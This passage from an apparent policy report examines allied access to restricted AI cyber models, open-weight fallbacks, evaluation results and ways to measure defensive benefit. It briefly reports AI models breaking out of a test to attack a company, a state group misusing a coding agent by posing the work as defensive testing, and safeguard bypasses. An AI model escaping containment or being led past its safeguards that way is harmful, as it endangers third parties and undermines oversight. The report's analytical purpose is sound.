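If ENISA had such an agreement, the provider could suspend an analyst's login immediately and without notice if there were evidence that someone had stolen it. If researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, the provider could block the risky function for the public while vetted agencies kept access to it, since those agencies already have permission to do most of what the safeguards prevent. A trade dispute between Brussels and Washington wouldn't be a permitted reason to suspend access. If a whole agency were suspended, American officials would have to give the ally's government a reason within,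 say, 48 hours and review the decision within a week.

The United States would still judge its own evidence, some of it secret. An ally could accept this if the agreement also gave it access to the previous version of the model while the newer one was unavailable. In June, some Glasswing members could keep working because Mythos Preview stayed on, though nobody had promised that it would.

### What each remedy protects

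Allied governments and their advisers have proposed several ways to make access more dependable, but only some would survive another order from Washington.

| Remedy | If Washington bars foreign users | If one provider stops | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice period in the contract | Little help, because the order overrides the contract | Time to move to another supplier | Probably a higher price |
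| Exemption for named cyber agencies | Access continues unless Washington withdraws the exemption | No help | Diplomatic effort |
| Standing forum | Faster talks, but no right to access | Little help | Officials' time |
| Second American provider | Helps if the order names only one company | A similar model stays available | A second contract and more training |
| Licensed closed model on national computers | The copy can still run, but updates and support may stop | Works until it is out of date | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
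| European model | Stays available | Stays available if the provider is not the one that stopped | Billions, if it is to match the frontier |
| Stored open-weight model | Stays available | Stays available | Similar computers, with weaker cyber skills |

**Notice and exemptions.** A notice period helps with events a provider can plan, such as a price rise or the retirement of an old model, but not with an order that takes effect the same day. An exemption can help with such an order, and the G7 leaders discussed one. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access. Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA*, relaying Bloomberg, adds that national cyber agencies would first check organisations for security risks. Diplomats cited by Reuters said delegations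 also discussed the idea with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order. The summit ended without an agreement.

The proposal would let allied governments vet applicants they know. Poland's cyber agency, for example, is better placed than the US Commerce Department to judge a Polish water company. But American officials would have to accept that judgement, and a government could be tempted to approve a state-owned company that it would reject if the company were private. The United States would probably want the power to veto individual applicants. Even with a veto, an exemption list is the least demanding remedy that could have kept allied agencies working in June.

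**A standing forum.** The German Marshall Fund essay proposes that a transatlantic working group settle export disputes before they damage relations. It would attach the group to a cybersecurity agreement that the US and the EU have promised to negotiate as part of their trade framework. Before the shut-off, Chatham House suggested that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels between governments and AI companies.

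Britain and the EU were both able to reach the White House in June, but it still refused Britain's request. A forum would therefore add little unless its members could enforce something, such as an exemption list or a duty to consult before a general ban. A purely transatlantic forum would also leave out Japan, South Korea and Australia, which OpenAI named as Trusted Access partners in July.

**Several providers.** A second supplier protects an agency against one company's bankruptcy, safety pause or technical failure. In a hypothetical example, an agency needs a model urgently. Each American provider has a 2% chance of being unavailable at that moment for its own reasons, and there is a 1% chance that an American order has closed all of them to foreigners. An agency with *k* providers finds itself without a model with probability

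1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.02^*k*)

The agency's risk of losing access is 3.0% with one provider, 1.04% with two and 1.00% with three. A second provider removes most of the risk, but a third hardly changes it, because the agency can't get below the 1% chance of a US order cutting off access without a model from outside American control.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. In practice, the only supplier country besides the United States is China, and a NATO member's cyber agency can hardly send details of its unpatched flaws to a Chinese company's service. It could run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer can't read its requests.

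Running a model on computers within a country's borders prevents a foreign company from switching it off remotely, but it doesn't make the country independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. It concluded that countries building data centres to escape American cloud services mostly end up depending on other American technology, such as chips. Chips already installed would keep working after an export ban, though, which would give the country time to look for replacements.

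**European models.** French leaders responded to the order by calling for more support for Mistral, but Mistral's reported talks with European banks don't show how good a cyber model it could build. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and build four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

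Training a leading model in late 2027 is expected to cost $1 billion to $3 billion. A country can train a less capable model for much less, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, reducing it to about an eighth after two years. Europe can therefore afford a model that matches the leading models of a year or two earlier, which would be enough for routine defence.

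France and Germany have started replacing some American suppliers. The German Marshall Fund essay reports that both countries' domestic intelligence services have dropped the American data company Palantir. These decisions show a willingness to make sacrifices for independence, but data analysis software is much easier to replace than Mythos.

No government can remotely withdraw an open-weight model once an agency has copied the weights to its own computers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off a July 2026 attack by OpenAI models that had broken out of a test.

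An agency can't use the weights without computers large enough to run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that month, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve it. Users must also accept a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so an agency's lawyers should read the licence before an emergency. The agency would also want to test a Chinese model for hidden behaviour before giving it access to government code.

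Future supply is uncertain too. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. Reports in July that the United States was considering restricting Chinese open-weight models led 179 start-up founders and companies to object. In a separate statement, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country should download the weights it may need while it lawfully can.

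### How much worse is the fallback?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly after its release and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the evaluators gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measured how far it got towards a working exploit. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a 32-step attack path would take a human expert about 20 hours.

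| Result | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

GLM-5.2, also Chinese, had been the best open-weight model at hacking until then. It scored 24% overall on the exploit test, and Kimi K3 scored 32%. Neither model completed an exploit, but the evaluators also gave credit for earlier stages, such as making the program crash. The gap on the network test is less certain because there were only ten attempts, though the average number of steps points the same way.

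These figures are partly too pessimistic about Kimi K3's usefulness to an allied agency. The evaluators switched off the filters around the American models, so they compared Kimi K3 with something like Daybreak Red, not with the public versions. OpenAI's public GPT‑5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced security requests, while Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work in the test. An agency that lost its trusted access but kept the public version of an American model might find the less capable Kimi K3 more useful for testing an exploit.

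The tests also measured attack skills, which are only part of what a defender needs. The exploit test started from known flaws, so it doesn't measure how well the model finds new ones, and neither test included writing a patch. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An agency can reasonably expect Kimi K3 to help with reading code and investigating an intrusion, but it shouldn't rely on the model to prove that a browser flaw allows a complete takeover.

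### How long a head start lasts

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model with similar results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag is therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

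The lag between closed and open models limits how long defenders can use an ability before anyone can download it without safeguards. It starts when the closed model is released, so allies who get access later have less time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and the Commission confirmed ENISA's access three months later. If the same lag applied, ENISA would have had one to four months left. One month is less than large companies take on average to patch a critical flaw. ENISA received OpenAI's Astra about a week after its release, so it would have had nearly the whole period to use it.

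Even a short interruption in access would matter if the head start is four to seven months. The licence requirement for Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, which is 8% to 15% of that time.

AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 made in April. At the usual pace, an open-weight model would match them between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 failed to complete any exploit in July, which suggests that matching them may take longer.

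The lag hardly matters for some attackers. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive testing, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Other attackers may steal an account. Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August that defenders had a "limited window" before AI-assisted attacks became much more common. Many of these companies sell the tools that defenders would buy, but AISI, which doesn't, also thinks the window is short.

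A shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models gives an ally less time to repair its systems before attackers can download a similar model. But the ally also loses less if Washington cuts off its access, because the open-weight model it has stored as a fallback is only a few months behind. An ally with dependable access should therefore use the newest model first for work that open-weight models can't yet do.

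### Practising for the next shut-off

An untested fallback may fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired licence or a script that works only with one company's model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly testing the switch from an American service to a domestic model. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US government similarly told its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of the systems that depend on them.

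At the alliance's cyber conference in November, NATO's Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe said that the alliance must be able to withstand disruption to its AI tools and called for realistic exercises in continuity and emergency support, according to The Brussels Times.

A national agency could start by blocking its American models for a day, without warning staff, and giving the staff a mock intrusion to investigate. The agency would learn how long it takes to switch to its stored fallback model and what that model misses. It should then repeat the exercise with an older case it has already solved with the American model, because public tests don't measure how well the fallback handles the agency's own code.

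## Judging whether shared access makes systems safer

An ally can use a frontier cyber model every day and be no safer, because finding a flaw protects nobody until operators install the fix. Evidence about shared access therefore covers a series of steps, from opening an account to preventing an attack.

| Measure | Example from 2026 | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access granted | OpenAI named Japan as a partner | Nobody uses the model |
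| Model used | NATO used up to 300 billion tokens in a month | The work turns up nothing real |
| Flaws confirmed | Maintainers confirmed 95% of the findings they assessed in a European review | Nobody writes a fix |
| Fixes published | Makers fixed four flaws that ENISA found | Operators don't install the fixes |
| Fixes installed | Unknown for the MikroTik routers | Attackers get in another way |
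| Incidents prevented | The MikroTik update stopped attacks already under way | Attackers return with a new flaw |

Each measure is weaker evidence than the one below it because the work can fail between the two. Suppose an agency confirms 100 flaws, makers fix 80 of them, and the agency's operators install 48 of those fixes. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%. At that rate, attackers would probably have used fewer than one of the 48 flaws closed.

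This estimate is crude and could easily be too low. Attackers can use a single flaw against thousands of victims, as they did with WannaCry, and some attacks go unnoticed. The 1.3% also covers flaws that somebody had already reported, which are less useful to attackers once people start patching them. Still, an agency that announces 100 confirmed flaws may have prevented one serious attack or none.

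The later measures take longer to collect and depend on more people. An agency can count confirmed flaws within weeks, but it may need half a year to learn how many operators installed the fixes.

### NATO's tokens, exercise and budget

OpenAI describes NATO's 300 billion tokens as "raw input and output tokens", which suggests that the total includes repeated text. An AI agent often sends the model the same code and notes again at every step. If it resends 100,000 tokens at each of 100 steps, the count reaches 10 million, although only 100,000 are distinct. A more efficient team could find more flaws with fewer tokens.

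NATO's communications agency, the NCIA, lacks good measures of its own. In December its head, Dylan Browne, acknowledged that the agency can't tell how many people use some of its applications or what they do with them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كيف يعيد «الناتو» تشكيل بنيته الرقمية لمواكبة الذكاء الاصطناعي والتهديدات السيبرانية؟* (2026). He was talking about the agency's digital services in general, not OpenAI's models specifically. The agency plans to start developing ways to measure use and user satisfaction within six months. High user satisfaction would be a better sign than a high token count, but it wouldn't show that NATO's networks had become harder to break into.

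Participants in NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. An exercise like this can show whether operators understand the tools and can stop an agent that goes wrong. But the organisers build the network and choose the problems, and mistakes don't disrupt real services such as hospitals. Help Net Security's account gives no scores and no comparison with teams that worked without the agents.

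In December, NATO officials discussed the alliance's spending on cyber defence. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reports the tenfold increase and says NATO uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Browne put annual spending between tens of millions of dollars and nearly hundreds of millions, but didn't say when the increase began. When Asharq Al-Awsat asked how many AI-assisted attacks NATO sees, he gave no number and said it was hard to tell an AI agent's attack from a person's.

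The NCIA's total technology spending, a separate figure, rose 30% to more than $2 billion a year, according to ECO's *Agência digital da NATO subiu despesa com tecnologia em 30%* (2026).

A tenfold increase in spending, which comes even before access on the chain, makes the model's effect harder to measure. If break-ins at NATO fell next year, the cause could be the model or anything else the money bought. The agency employs about 4,500 people and has 300 unfilled technology jobs, so it may also be short of people to act on what the model finds.

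### What a 95% confirmation rate leaves out

The best published result from allied use comes from a review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. They examined 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and other tools, including a security plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of the 88 possible flaws that maintainers assessed, 95% were real, so the maintainers had to deal with only four false reports. Help Net Security reported these figures in November.

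The confirmation rate may depend as much on screening by the agencies' staff as on the models. The article doesn't say how many findings the agencies discarded before contacting maintainers. If the models had produced 400 candidates and the staff had discarded 312, maintainers would still have confirmed 84 of the remaining 88. But only 21% of the models' candidates would have become confirmed flaws, and the staff would have had to sort through all 400.

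Nor does the rate show how many flaws the reviewers missed. One way to estimate this is to search the same code twice, independently, and see how much the results overlap. If one search finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

*a* × *b* / *m*

With 40 flaws in one search, 30 in the other and 12 in both, the estimated total is 100. Together the searches found 58 different flaws, so they missed about 42. Two AI models will often find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The agencies should treat 100 as a minimum.

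A confirmed flaw can also be trivial, though half of the vulnerabilities that AI discovers let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine remotely, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. That figure covers AI discoveries in general and may not hold for these 84. A flaw in a public login page should count for more than one in an internal tool, because flaws in internet-facing software have been the highest-impact way into EU institutions for two years running, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*.

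Finally, the agencies might have found the same flaws without a restricted model. For example, the most serious of ENISA's four fixed flaws was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking vulnerabilities. The program didn't check whether an account recovery link had already been used, so an attacker with an old link could reset the password and take over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. A fuzzer, an older kind of tool that feeds a program random input to make it crash, would probably have missed this flaw because it doesn't cause a crash. But a human tester could have found it by using the same link twice.

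The 84 confirmed issues may include these four, so adding the two results could count some flaws twice. Published fixes are known only for the four.

Britain has reported more vulnerabilities than ENISA. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that government departments found more than 400 in hackathons with frontier models. Britain and ENISA searched different code, so the counts don't show which used the models better. The government also says it patched hundreds of the vulnerabilities. If these were in the departments' own systems, the patches are installed fixes, which are better evidence of improved security than confirmed flaws.

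Public statements about other allies mostly concern access. Help Net Security reports results for ENISA and Poland but none for France, Germany or Ukraine. Australia's confirmation in June and Japan's place on OpenAI's July list show only that the two countries have access.

### Installed fixes and prevented attacks

Operators often install published fixes too late to prevent attacks. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) cites an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took over three months to patch critical systems. Joos reports that among flaws with a confirmed attack in the first half of 2026, the median time from disclosure to first attack was 80 days, down from 120 a year earlier. A provider that takes over 90 days to patch would fix more than half of those flaws only after the first attack.

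Attackers exploited about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure, so even an operator who installed every fix immediately could have been a victim. Allied access could help most with flaws attacked this early, if defenders find them before attackers do.

One year of break-in counts from one country is very weak evidence of whether access works. Suppose a country averages 20 serious break-ins a year and the model prevents a fifth of them, leaving 16. If break-ins happen independently, the country would have 16 or fewer in about 22% of years even without the model. A better-equipped agency may also detect intrusions it used to miss, which would raise the count. And countries under heavy attack, like Ukraine, have a strong claim to early access, so a simple comparison with other countries could make the model look harmful.

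One incident proves little about whether shared access makes systems safer, as Canada's experience shows. Its cyber centre confirmed in June that it had access to Mythos. In November the government discovered a breach of the online system it uses for permits to trade controlled goods such as firearms. BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that the breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, but doesn't say whether anyone had used a frontier model to examine the system. To learn which step failed, investigators could find out whether anyone had searched the system, whether the search had found the weakness the attackers used, and whether anyone had tried to fix it.

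A blocked attack is better evidence that shared access makes systems safer than a year without incidents. For each flaw it fixes, an agency could set up an alert that goes off when someone tries to exploit that flaw. If the agency found a flaw in March, operators installed the fix in April and attackers tried to exploit the flaw in June, the fix almost certainly prevented some break-ins. CERT Polska came close to getting this kind of evidence with MikroTik, but the attackers had started before the patch came out.

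### A test an ally could run

An ally needs to know what a restricted model adds to the tools it could use anyway. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, says in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) that many commercially available models can already find vulnerabilities with simple prompts. The European Commission's action plan likewise says that existing models, "including open ones", can already improve the EU's cyber resilience. If both sources are right, an ally might get much of the benefit without special access.

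The EU is in a good position to find out. It was testing Chinese open-weight models in October, according to Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*. ENISA and CERT-EU are also building their own testing platform with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Clubic reports. A fair test could work like this:

1. The agency chooses about 30 programs that it or its operators use, including internet-facing software and the government's own code. It does this before running any model, so that nobody can pick programs that suit the restricted one.
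2. An outside team hides some flaws in test copies of the programs. The agency can then see what each search missed. Old, published flaws would be unsuitable because a model may have read about them in training.
3. Separate teams search the code with existing tools, a public model and the restricted model. Each search gets the same budget and staff time, because a cheap model that runs five times may find as much as an expensive one that runs once.
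4. Reviewers reproduce the findings and rate their severity without knowing which search produced them.
5. The agency follows every confirmed flaw for six months. It counts a fix as installed when at least 90% of the affected machines under its responsibility have it.

An open-weight model could be a fourth entrant, which would show how much the ally would lose if Washington cut off its access again.

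The main result should be the total cost divided by the number of installed fixes. The total includes checking, reporting and installing as well as the search itself, so it rises with the number of findings. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Existing tools | Public model | Restricted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | €200,000 | €260,000 | €320,000 |
| Confirmed flaws | 20 | 45 | 60 |
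| Installed fixes | 12 | 24 | 28 |
| Cost per installed fix | €16,700 | €10,800 | €11,400 |

The restricted model costs €60,000 more than the public one. It confirms 15 more flaws, at €4,000 each, but leads to only four more installed fixes, at €15,000 each. The money is well spent if those four flaws would have let an attacker shut down a power station. If they are ordinary flaws, the agency might do better to spend the €60,000 on technicians, because operators haven't yet fixed 21 of the flaws confirmed in the public model's search.

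When the agency calculates the cost of access, it should use the normal price even if it pays less. OpenAI's $1 billion programme subsidises many defenders, but a model that is worth using only while it is free is a poor basis for national defence. The agency should also include the cost of supervising users.

A search for flaws tests only part of what a restricted model can do. Public models refuse to write many exploits, so the restricted one may help more with proving that a flaw is real or that a fix works. The agency should record how many hours each team spends on those tasks. An exercise would be a good place to test how well the model helps investigate a live attack. About 1,300 people from 29 NATO countries and partner states took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise in 2026, according to UNN. At the next one, the organisers could give the model to half the teams, chosen at random,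 and compare how long the two groups take to find the intruder.

### The harms to count

Even accurate reports add to maintainers' workload. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Few of them include a fix. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that maintainers now face an influx of relevant findings as well as poor ones.

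A high confirmation rate can hide how much work reports create for maintainers. If five allied agencies sent maintainers the same 88 findings as the European review, they would receive 440 reports about 84 real issues. Each agency could still claim that 95% of its reports were correct. An ally should therefore count the hours maintainers spend on reports, including duplicates.

ENISA (2026) expects that more frequent patching will cause more service disruptions, so the ally should also record how long its services are down.

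Misuse and leaks are harder to count because the people responsible hide them. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen jobs and finds no misuse, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all jobs involve misuse. If the agency runs 100,000 jobs a month, nearly 1,000 of them could still involve misuse. A finding of no misuse therefore means little unless the agency also says how many jobs the auditor checked.

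The ally shouldn't subtract these harms from the number of fixes to get a single score, because a safer tax system doesn't compensate a journalist whose phone an agency has hacked.

### When to narrow access

An ally and its provider should agree in advance which results would lead to narrower access, because once a programme is running, the provider will want to keep its customer and the agency its tool. The thresholds below are a starting point, and an agency with riskier access should set stricter ones.

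| Sign of failure | Response |
| --- | --- |
| In two successive tests, the restricted model offers no important advantage over a public one | Move most users to the public model |
| Confirmed flaws wait longer for a fix each quarter | Pause new searches and put the staff on repairs |
| Maintainers reject more than a fifth of an agency's reports | Let only a small team submit findings until the rate improves |
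| An agency can't say who ran a job or why | Admit no more of its users, and suspend the accounts it can't explain |
| A thief uses an account for more than a week before anyone notices | Remove exploit writing until monitoring improves |
| An agency uses a flaw from the programme for spying | Suspend the agency |

A single break-in shouldn't be on this list, because even a well-run programme will miss some flaws. A fall in the number of flaws found is also ambiguous, since the code may have improved or the search may have got worse. If the model still finds as many of the test's hidden flaws as before, the code has probably improved.
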